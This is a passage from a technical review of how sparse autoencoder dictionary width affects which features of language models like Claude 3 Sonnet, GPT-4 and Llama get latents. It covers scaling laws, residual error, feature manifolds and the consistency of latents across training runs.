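1 billion / 0.36 ≈ 2.8 billion latents

Anthropic has not published the length of Claude 3 Sonnet's activation vectors. If we assume 4,096 numbers, and count an encoder row and a decoder direction for each latent, the autoencoder would have

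2 × 2.8 billion × 4,096 ≈ 23 trillion parameters

and it would cover a single layer.

Better training would lower this total. If only 7 per cent of latents were dead, as in the 16-million-latent dictionary of Gao and colleagues, about 1.1 billion latents and 9 trillion parameters would be enough. But the usual test counts a latent as dead if it doesn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens has only a 1 per cent chance of passing, even if it works perfectly. The method that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents would then start training it to reduce other errors. They note that, as a result, their latents can't fire much less often than about once in 10 million tokens.

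Templeton and colleagues point out that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction, because several latents can express it in combination. In their example, a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Combinations can greatly reduce the number of latents needed. One latent for each of the 50 US states and three for city sizes, 53 in total, could describe 150 kinds of city, although two would have to fire each time instead of one. The missing boroughs may be stored this way. If so, the dictionary still represents them, but a search for one latent per borough would miss them, and an alarm built on a single latent would not work.

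### Reconstruction error against width

Gao and colleagues measured a different benefit of width, lower reconstruction error, in two ways. First, they found the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute. This error fell as a power law, with each doubling of compute reducing it by roughly the same proportion, though the smallest autoencoders did not fit the trend. Second, they trained each autoencoder until it stopped improving, however much compute that took. They prefer to move towards the second approach because an autoencoder's purpose is to provide good latents, and low error is only a means to that.

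For autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4, the error depended on both the number of latents, n, and the number active on each token, k:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here the error is one minus the explained variance. The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The right-hand term does not contain n, so no amount of width reduces it. With 32 active latents, the formula simplifies to

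error = 1.49 / n^0.163 + 0.20

| Latents | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (2²⁰) | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 17 million (2²⁴) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1.1 billion (2³⁰) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The bottom rows are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues did not have the resources to train their dictionary of 16 million latents to convergence, so they left it out of the fit. The formula also fails when k, the number of active latents, approaches the length of the activation vector. Still, the fitted curve suggests that error falls slowly as the dictionary grows. With 32 active latents, halving the reducible part of the error takes about 70 times as many latents. Increasing the number of active latents is far more effective. A dictionary of a million latents with 128 active has the same error as one of roughly 75 million with 32 active.

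However, latents are harder to interpret when more of them are active at once. When Gao and colleagues tried to explain latents in GPT-2 Small by simple patterns of tokens, the patterns fitted best in dictionaries with many latents and few active ones. Increasing the number of active latents, k, improved two other measures up to a point: how well the best single latent could perform 61 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or the language of a text, and whether removing a latent affected only a few of the model's predictions. All three measures generally improved as the dictionary grew.

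This result favours wider dictionaries more than Klotz and colleagues' tests with edited pictures or the first-letter experiments did. The findings are compatible, because a larger dictionary can contain a better match for a given task while its general latents acquire more exceptions. We cannot infer from a lower reconstruction error which effect matters more for a particular concept.

### Larger language models

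Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language models of several sizes that shared GPT-4's design and training method. With k fixed at 32, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and each doubling of the dictionary removed a smaller proportion of their error. A dictionary wide enough for one model will therefore probably be too small for a larger one.

This is the most direct evidence that dictionaries have to grow with the model, but it does not show how much of the extra width goes to new concepts. A larger model may represent more features, or it may have more of them active on each token. In the second case, a fixed k of 32 would leave more of them out, and raising k might help more than adding latents. Some features might also have a more complicated shape in a larger model and take several latents each. Increasing k along with model size would help separate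 the first two explanations.

Both companies thought their largest dictionaries were far too small. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model has, and that they had no estimate of the total. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work of Gao and colleagues, suggested that a full map of a frontier model may need "billions or trillions of features". OpenAI did not explain how it arrived at this range, which spans a factor of 1,000 or more.

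### What training costs and how researchers choose the width

The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training tokens. Wider dictionaries also need more tokens. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an autoencoder must see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the number of tokens has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute then grows with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion, an increase of about 83 times, would multiply the compute by about 6,900.

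Gao and colleagues measured slower growth. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to converge increased as n^0.65, which would put the factor at about 1,500. They warn that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually fire on almost none of the training tokens.

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens and had to divide it into 512 parts to fit it on their hardware. They also wrote code that skips calculations for inactive latents, which in theory reduces the computation by up to six times. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model, and concluded that the field needs considerably more efficient methods. Both groups suggested borrowing the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of a network runs on each input.

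A dictionary's width mostly reflects how much compute was available. Templeton and colleagues trained many small autoencoders, found which combination of width and training time gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and extrapolated to choose the training time for the largest run. The best width rose somewhat faster with compute than the best training time did. The three widths they used are powers of two (2²⁰, 2²² and 2²⁵), a common convention in computing that is unrelated to the number of concepts in the model.

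Some newer dictionaries are narrower. The dictionaries that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-30B-A3B in 2026 are 1/32 as wide as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. None of their latents counted as dead, although the test was more lenient, so the difference in useful latents is probably smaller than the difference in width. If these dictionaries followed the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept would need to occur about once in a million tokens to have a 50% chance of having its own latent. Nobody has tested whether the rule holds for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

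Cost also limits what other researchers can study. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), a study of how concepts appear in transformer activations, notes that few trained autoencoders are public because training at scale is so expensive. The public ones usually cover specific layers of particular models, and they are hard to transfer to others.

### The error that remains

The scaling law has a term that does not depend on width, which implies that even a very large dictionary would leave some error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this leftover error, which they call dark matter, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used about 247,000 activation vectors from each of several language models, including Gemma 2 9B, and public autoencoders of many widths.

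For each vector x, they computed the error e = x − x̂ and then looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the original vector:

e = Bx + remainder

If the dictionary lacks a latent for a feature whose direction is nearly perpendicular to the others, the error contains that feature. A matrix B can recover it from x, because the feature's strength is easy to read from x. Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. Features that the dictionary has not yet learned should therefore fall mostly in the linear error.

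The matrix predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error, depending on the model, layer and autoencoder. It predicted a smaller share as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the total error also shrank, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size for a given L0. As an invented example, a small dictionary might leave 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, with 15 per cent linear and 15 per cent nonlinear. A larger one might leave 24 per cent, with the linear part down to 9 per cent and the nonlinear part still at 15 per cent.

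If that pattern continued, widening the dictionary alone would never bring the error below the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error stayed the same size across more than a tenfold range of widths, which is good evidence for those two layers. In four other layers, the nonlinear error decreased somewhat as the dictionaries grew, although there were too few autoencoders to be sure of the trend. The limit may therefore apply only in some parts of a network.

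Three tests suggest that the two parts of the error differ. An autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for one trained on the linear error. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points lower on automatic interpretability. The size of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation vector than that of the linear error, which would be surprising if the nonlinear error were just a sum of missing features. The differences in the first two tests are modest, so some of the nonlinear error may consist of ordinary features that a better autoencoder could learn.

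When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the language model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A dictionary that never captures the nonlinear part will therefore miss information the model uses.

Researchers tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear part of the error. The first kept the trained decoder directions but used a slower search to choose which latents fire and how strongly. This lowered the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor encoder is not its main cause. The second used the outputs of autoencoders on earlier components of the network. These individually predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error, most of which remains unexplained.

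Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues found that multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well. Researchers can therefore identify text on which a larger dictionary will probably do badly before they train it. Even if its average error is lower, the larger dictionary may still do badly on the hardest passages.

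### Training on specialised text

If a concept is too rare for a general dictionary, researchers can make it more common in the training text instead of adding latents. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this in *Decoding Dark Matter*, where "dark matter" means rare features that have no latent. They started with a public autoencoder of 16,384 latents for the language model Gemma-2b. Using 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a seed, they searched a general collection of web text for similar passages, gathered 13.9 million tokens, and continued training the autoencoder on them.

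The frequency rule suggests why this might work. Suppose a physics term occurs 1,000 times in 10 billion tokens of web text, or once in 10 million. A general dictionary would need about 10 million alive latents to have an even chance of learning it. If the search gathers all 1,000 occurrences into a collection of 14 million tokens, the term occurs once in 14,000, often enough that a dictionary with 16,384 latents could learn it.

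Muhamed and colleagues compared the specialised autoencoder with a version of the same autoencoder that was further trained on general web text. At a given L0, the specialised version did less damage to the model's predictions on physics text. It also did better on physics questions and answers, which have a different format from the papers in the seed. Searching for text by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, which generalised poorly to the questions and answers. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the questions and answers.

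To see whether rare concepts had gained latents, the researchers listed the ten tokens that each latent most encourages the model to produce, then measured what share of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised autoencoder covered many more of the rare tokens, and these often corresponded to physics concepts. The width was the same, so the improvement came from the choice of training text. The result also helps with the question that the study of Claude 3 Sonnet left open. Because the language model had not changed, how often a concept appears in the autoencoder's own training text must at least partly explain which concepts get latents.

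The test is indirect, since a latent that promotes a technical word may not fire on every discussion of the idea behind it. It also does not measure recall or absorption. A dictionary of fixed size may lose some of its general concepts when it is specialised.

Common concepts still dominate within a specialised collection, so Muhamed and colleagues also changed how training combines the losses on different tokens. Instead of the average, they used

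tilted loss = (1/t) × ln(average of exp(t × loss on each token))

If four tokens have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. With t = 1, the tilted loss is about 3.7, and it approaches 5, the largest loss, as t increases. Training therefore gives more weight to the tokens that the autoencoder reconstructs worst, which tend to include the rare concepts. The researchers report that this improved recall but made individual latents less precise, and so less suitable for controlled edits. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for an alarm, provided someone checks the additional false positives.

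The researchers tested specialised latents (trained with the ordinary loss) on a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses in short biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender. Removing latents that carried information about gender made the classifier fairer, and using specialised latents instead of general ones raised accuracy on the group it classified least accurately by 12.5 per cent. The researchers used balanced data to choose which latents to remove and how many, so a user without such data might get worse results.

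Specialised training takes much less compute than training a dictionary of billions of latents. The physics experiments each took under 12 hours on four graphics processors. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the method as a response to a general weakness of autoencoders on rare concepts. However, someone must choose the subject and supply at least a few examples. Five biographies were enough for the classifier experiment. An investigator who suspects that a model has learned something about a particular toxin can collect text about toxins and train on it. There is no seed text for a rare concept that nobody suspects, so a general dictionary would have to be wide enough to find it without specialised training.

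## Concepts that occupy more than one direction

A wider dictionary captures rarer concepts only if the extra latents go to concepts that don't yet have one. They would if every feature were a single direction that needed a single latent, but some features take up two or more dimensions, and training can assign a large part of the dictionary to just one of these.

### Why weekdays may form a circle

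A circle can keep every day of the week next to both its neighbours, but a straight line can't, because Sunday is followed by Monday. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is 51.4 degrees further round, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). "Two days later" is then a turn of 103 degrees from any starting day. The two coordinates together make one feature with two dimensions. Neither is a concept on its own, since the first is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. Researchers call a feature whose values fill a curve or a surface a feature manifold.

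*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent days and months as circles, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day falls a given number of days after another. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1-8B represents ages, temperatures and colours as curved shapes. When they moved an activation vector gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

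It is less clear that the positions between the days mean anything in ordinary text. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether activation vectors lie there because the preceding text shifts all the days together. It takes web passages that end in a weekday, replaces that weekday with each of the seven days, and compares the resulting vectors. If context accounts for the spread, the network may represent the days as seven shifting points rather than a continuous ring, and seven latents might be enough.

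### Covering a circle with single directions

Suppose the points do fill a circle of radius 1, and only one latent may fire on each. A latent whose direction is θ degrees from a point reconstructs that point with an error of at least sin θ. With 7 evenly spaced latents, each covers an arc of 51 degrees, and points midway between two latents have the largest error, 0.43. With 70, each covers 5.1 degrees and the largest error falls to 0.045, about a tenth as much, but no finite number of latents brings it to zero.

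If two latents can be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, one each for right, left, up and down. But in an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, more latents would still reduce the penalty, because the activations add up to less when the active latents point in nearly the same direction as the input.

| Latents | Average squared error, one active | Average L1 penalty for exact reconstruction, two active (λ = 0.1) |
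|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.127 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 0.107 |
| 70 | 0.0007 | 0.100 |

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove general versions of both effects. For a feature that fills a sphere in its own subspace, adding another direction within that subspace lowers the best achievable L1 loss even if the existing directions already span it. This proof doesn't cover TopK autoencoders. The other result applies to any method that limits how many latents can fire for one feature:

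number of latents ≥ C × (t / ε)^((d − k) / k)

Here d is the number of dimensions the feature occupies, k is the number of latents that may fire for it (fewer than d), t is the distance of its points from the origin, ε is the largest error allowed, and C does not depend on ε. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, as in the example. For an eight-dimensional feature with one active latent, the exponent is 7, so halving the error multiplies the minimum number of latents by 128. With four active latents, the exponent falls to 1. If d latents may fire, a fixed set of d directions is enough, or 2d if activations cannot be negative. The theorem assumes that the feature's values fill at least a small patch of the sphere, so it would not apply to seven isolated points, such as the days of the week.

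### How training allocates latents

A feature that can always use another latent competes with features that have none. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as a division of N latents among features, ranked from the commonest to the rarest, so as to minimise

total loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

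where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it with that many. The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features are perpendicular. Absorption violates this, as they acknowledge.

A one-dimensional feature has a loss of 1 without a latent and λ with one. More latents gain nothing. The first latent therefore lowers the total loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), which is largest for the commonest features, so the best use of N latents is to give one each to the N commonest. Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency falls with rank as

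pᵢ ∝ 1 / i^(1 + α)

A large α means that features become rare quickly. With one-dimensional features, the total loss then falls in proportion to 1/N^α, a power law like those researchers observe.

For a manifold, they assume that the loss falls gradually as it receives latents:

L(n) = 1 / n^β

When β is small, the loss falls slowly as a manifold gets more latents, so the manifold can use many of them. Suppose a manifold occurs on 10 per cent of tokens and β is 0.1. Its second latent lowers the total loss by 0.0067, its tenth by 0.0008 and its hundredth by 0.00006. A latent for a one-dimensional feature that occurs on one token in 20,000 would lower the loss by at most 0.00005, so the manifold gets a hundredth latent before that feature gets any.

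If every feature is a manifold with the same β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N when β is larger than α, and as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)) when β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, widening the dictionary tenfold increases the number of features found by a factor of only 5.4, and the number of features per latent falls towards zero as the dictionary grows.

One manifold is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the commonest feature was a manifold. With β far below α, 100 million latents found just 3 million features. We can check this by hand. The best allocation is the one at which another latent on the manifold would save exactly as much as one for the next undiscovered feature:

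β / n^(1 + β) = 1 / i^(1 + α)

For β = 0.1 and 100 million latents in total, the solution is about 3.3 million features, with nearly 97 million latents on the manifold.

### Whether real dictionaries do this

Nobody knows either exponent for a real network. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by how often they fire. Frequency fell with rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other. They take this to suggest that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. That looks like a mistake, because in their model the power is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative and therefore smaller than β. Both their interpretation and this correction also assume that each feature has only one latent, which is the assumption in question.

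Michaud and colleagues estimated β by training small autoencoders on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss fell slowly. In the higher dimensions they tried, it could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05 for six to eight dimensions. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. Features in real networks vary in strength, so the researchers think this second result is probably the best argument that manifolds cause no serious trouble.

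Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in trained dictionaries. Neighbouring latents on a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62 if there are 7 of them and 0.996 if there are 70, so a heavily tiled circle should produce many near-duplicate latents. Autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had few. Some had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, each of those neighbours was dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, and they wonder whether training had begun to tile a manifold there before the duplicates died. An autoencoder for the image classifier Inception-v1 had many more near-duplicates, though these could be copies of the same latent.

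The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet does not settle whether discovery is steady. In the mathematical model, the rarest feature to receive a latent has a frequency proportional to 1/N^(1 + min(α, β)). Templeton and colleagues observed roughly 1/N, which suggests that the smaller exponent is close to zero but doesn't show whether it is α or β. The power-law fall in reconstruction error doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because both produce one, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

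### What each encoder can pick out

Even in a large dictionary, a single latent can fail to capture a concept that lies on a manifold. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every encoder design builds in an assumption about the shape of concepts and does badly on concepts of other shapes. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. On the weekday circle, such a boundary can separate Tuesday from the other days. But if the whole circle is on one side of a boundary, so is its centre, so no single latent of this kind can fire for every weekday and stay silent for a point in the middle unless the weekdays also share a separate direction.

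The boundaries of a TopK latent depend on the scores of the other latents, so they can separate concepts that lie at different angles. However, k is the same for every input, which is a drawback when concepts have different numbers of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. The researchers also tested five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each spanning between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

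Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder called SpaDE, in which a latent responds to how close the input is to a learned reference point. The activations must add up to 1, but any number of latents can share that total. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. On activation vectors from the image model DINOv2, it had latents that matched four of ten photograph classes perfectly. SpaDE relies on its own assumption that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that its latents can become too specialised.

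All their tests used mutually exclusive concepts, but a single token in a language model can carry many concepts at once. A group of latents may also hold a concept even when the best single latent has a low F1. Still, the tests show that two autoencoders of the same width can divide the same activation vectors into different concepts, so the list of concepts an autoencoder produces depends partly on its design.

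### Fragments in Llama 3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In capture, the same few latents fire on every point, and their activation values encode the point's position. In shattering, each latent fires on its own region of the manifold, and few fire together. In dilution, many overlapping latents fire, and no small group of them represents the whole manifold.

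In an experiment with artificial data, researchers built vectors from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on them. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active. With fewer active latents the manifolds shattered, and with many more they became diluted.

They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B, with 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, and studied only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each known manifold, they built up a group of latents one at a time, always adding the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the group had many more latents than the manifold has dimensions, so they found that the manifolds were diluted rather than captured.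 For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that tracked the decade. The list of latents does not show that these belong to one feature.

Bhalla and colleagues searched for such groups without labels by fitting an Ising model, a method from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or separately, after accounting for the other latents. They recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Similarity between decoder directions was a poor guide to which latents belonged together, though they compared only nine latents from three manifolds. If that holds more widely, the search for near-duplicates in Gemma-2-2B could have missed a lot of tiling. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents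 after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

### Making a subspace the basic unit

Dalili and Mahdavi build the groups into the autoencoder instead. Their design, SASA, switches whole groups of latents on or off, keeping the groups with the largest combined activation. Latents in an active group can take any value, positive or negative, without a sparsity penalty, so a single group can represent a circle.

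They tested this on artificial vectors, each combining four of 256 features that had between 1 and 16 dimensions. TopK and SASA each had 4,096 decoder directions. They counted the TopK latents responsible for 90 per cent of the reconstruction within a feature's subspace, and the SASA groups needed to span 90 per cent of that subspace.

| Autoencoder | Active latents | 1 dimension | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
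|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, latents per feature | 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| TopK, latents per feature | 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| SASA, groups of 16 per feature | 64 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| SASA, groups of 8 per feature | 32 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

With 64 active latents, TopK used about two per dimension, the level at which Michaud and colleagues saw the loss stop falling. Halving the number of active latents changed little for most features, but it raised the count for 16-dimensional ones about twentyfold, to 647. Those latents explained only 47 per cent of the variance in the feature's subspace, compared with 83 per cent for SASA. Fragmentation here began abruptly once there were too few active latents for all the features. The table also makes SASA's advantage look somewhat larger than it is, because 1.2 groups of 16 contain about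 19 decoder directions, modestly fewer than TopK's 31.8 latents.

In GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA, a dictionary of 4,096 groups of six latents, with ordinary dictionaries of 24,576 latents. They picked one group that detected a family of concepts, such as weekdays, and trained a classifier to identify which member was present from the group's values. The classifier was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent when using up to six latents from the best ordinary dictionary. SASA also had less absorption on the first-letter task at an L0 of 120, though BatchTopK had slightly less at 60. SASA's reconstructions damaged the model's predictions more than those of ordinary dictionaries. Descriptions of its groups also predicted their activity less accurately, at 83 per cent against 86 to 88 for ordinary latents.

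The groups affect what a model does. In sentences that called for a weekday name, removing the weekday group's subspace from a layer of Mistral-7B lowered the probability the model gave to weekday names from 90 to 45 per cent. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

However, a group can represent more than one feature. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. We also can't tell how many dimensions a feature has from the size of its group. SASA includes a penalty meant to shrink unused dimensions, but in another artificial test, groups that matched one-dimensional features still used about four dimensions.

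### Counting latents and counting features

If every feature were one direction, an ideal dictionary with no dead or duplicate latents would contain as many latents as features. If some features are manifolds, the number of latents can exceed the number of features without limit. A circle, for example, is one feature, but reconstructing it with one latent active at a time takes 32 latents for a worst error of 10 per cent of its radius, 315 for 1 per cent and 3,142 for 0.1 per cent. If two latents can be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct it perfectly.

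In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the average number of latents per discovered feature keeps growing with the dictionary when β is smaller than α. A dictionary of 100 million live latents could therefore represent 100 million features or 3 million, and we could not determine which from its size and reconstruction error. To calculate the number of features from the number of latents, a researcher would need to know the shape of each feature, how much error to allow, and how many latents may fire for each feature.

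## Whether there is a fixed set of features to find

Counting a model's features makes sense only if there is a definite list to count. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the members of such a list canonical units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. The list would have to be complete and unique, with no equally good alternative. Its members would have to be atomic, meaning that none breaks down into smaller features. If such a list exists, its length is the natural target for dictionary size.

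### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compare dictionaries of different sizes by a method they call stitching. They add the contribution of one latent from a large dictionary to the reconstruction of a small one. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the small dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small dictionary already represented that information, and the sum now includes it twice. In that case, they remove the similar latents from the small dictionary and insert their counterparts from the large one.

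Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by direction. For GPT-2 Small, a latent counted as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, the limit was 0.4. They chose both values after exploring the data.

Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smallest dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error was 22 per cent higher on text where this latent fires than on other text, while the error of the dictionary that contains the latent was 13 per cent higher. Leask and colleagues then converted the smallest dictionary step by step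 into one with 12,288 latents, first adding the latents that had no close counterpart and then swapping the rest in groups. On average, both kinds of step lowered the error.

Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete. This is what we would expect if there were a long fixed list of features, because a small dictionary has room for only part of it. The evidence on whether features are atomic is a more serious objection to a fixed list.

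### Latents made of smaller parts

During stitching, some latents in the larger dictionary resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two fire for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only the "blue square" latent fires. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations because fewer latents fire, which is also why it favours absorption. But the combinations add no information, and "blue" no longer has its own latent.

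Representing combinations takes more latents, so training can produce them only when the dictionary is large enough. If this explanation is right, a wider dictionary may contain fewer atomic latents than a narrow one.

They looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder takes each of 49,152 directions as input, in place of an activation vector, and approximates it using a few of its own 2,304 latents, called meta-latents. On average, four meta-latents were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

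Given descriptions of the active meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from an ordinary dictionary, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. This suggests that latents in a large dictionary are partly built from those in a small one.

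But the meta-latents explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the decoder directions. The description "famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck, so some of the remaining 45 per cent may be what distinguishes Einstein from him. If a latent were only a combination of "blue" and "square", those two components would explain it fully. The result is therefore good evidence that latents share components, but weaker evidence that they consist entirely of them. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary widths and keep the one that suits the task.

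### Training again from a different random start

If there is a fixed set of features to find, every training run should produce the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

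They compared the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm because latents have no natural order. The algorithm pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

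By this test the two runs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents, and runs on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its best match in another run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, though one would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries converged on a fixed list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation vectors, but that researchers should not treat it as an inventory of what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also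 reports that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same when the random seed changes.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider this too pessimistic. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on another layer of Pythia-160M, and the average similarity over all pairs reached about 0.80 for TopK. An average is a more lenient measure than a count of close matches. If half the pairs have a similarity of 1 and half have 0.6, the average is 0.8, but only half the latents count as shared. For each design, they also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The two studies also disagree about which designs are more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older L1 penalty than with TopK, while TopK and BatchTopK did best in Song and colleagues' tests.

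In both studies, the results vary with how often a latent fires. For TopK, Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for the latents that fire least often and 0.96 for those that fire most often.

### How runs can disagree about a list that exists

Dictionaries trained from different seeds can differ simply because they are the wrong size, even when there is a fixed set of features to find, so such differences are not strong evidence against a fixed set. Song and colleagues tested this with artificial data built from a known set of features. When an autoencoder had 160 latents for 80 features, its average similarity to the true features was 0.95. Two such autoencoders had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other, because several latents could represent the same feature about equally well and each run kept a different selection. With 80 latents for 800 features, the autoencoders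 had a similarity of 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 to each other. In a small test where the number of latents matched the number of features, agreement between autoencoders was high, at about 0.97.

Dictionaries can also disagree because training stopped too early. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on various amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. By the same strict test that Paulo and Belrose used, 2 per cent of latents matched after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to its final quality much sooner, so a researcher who watches only reconstruction error may stop training before the latents have settled. Stopping too early may also explain part of why overlap falls as dictionaries get wider, since larger dictionaries need more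 tokens and Paulo and Belrose held other settings constant when they changed the width.

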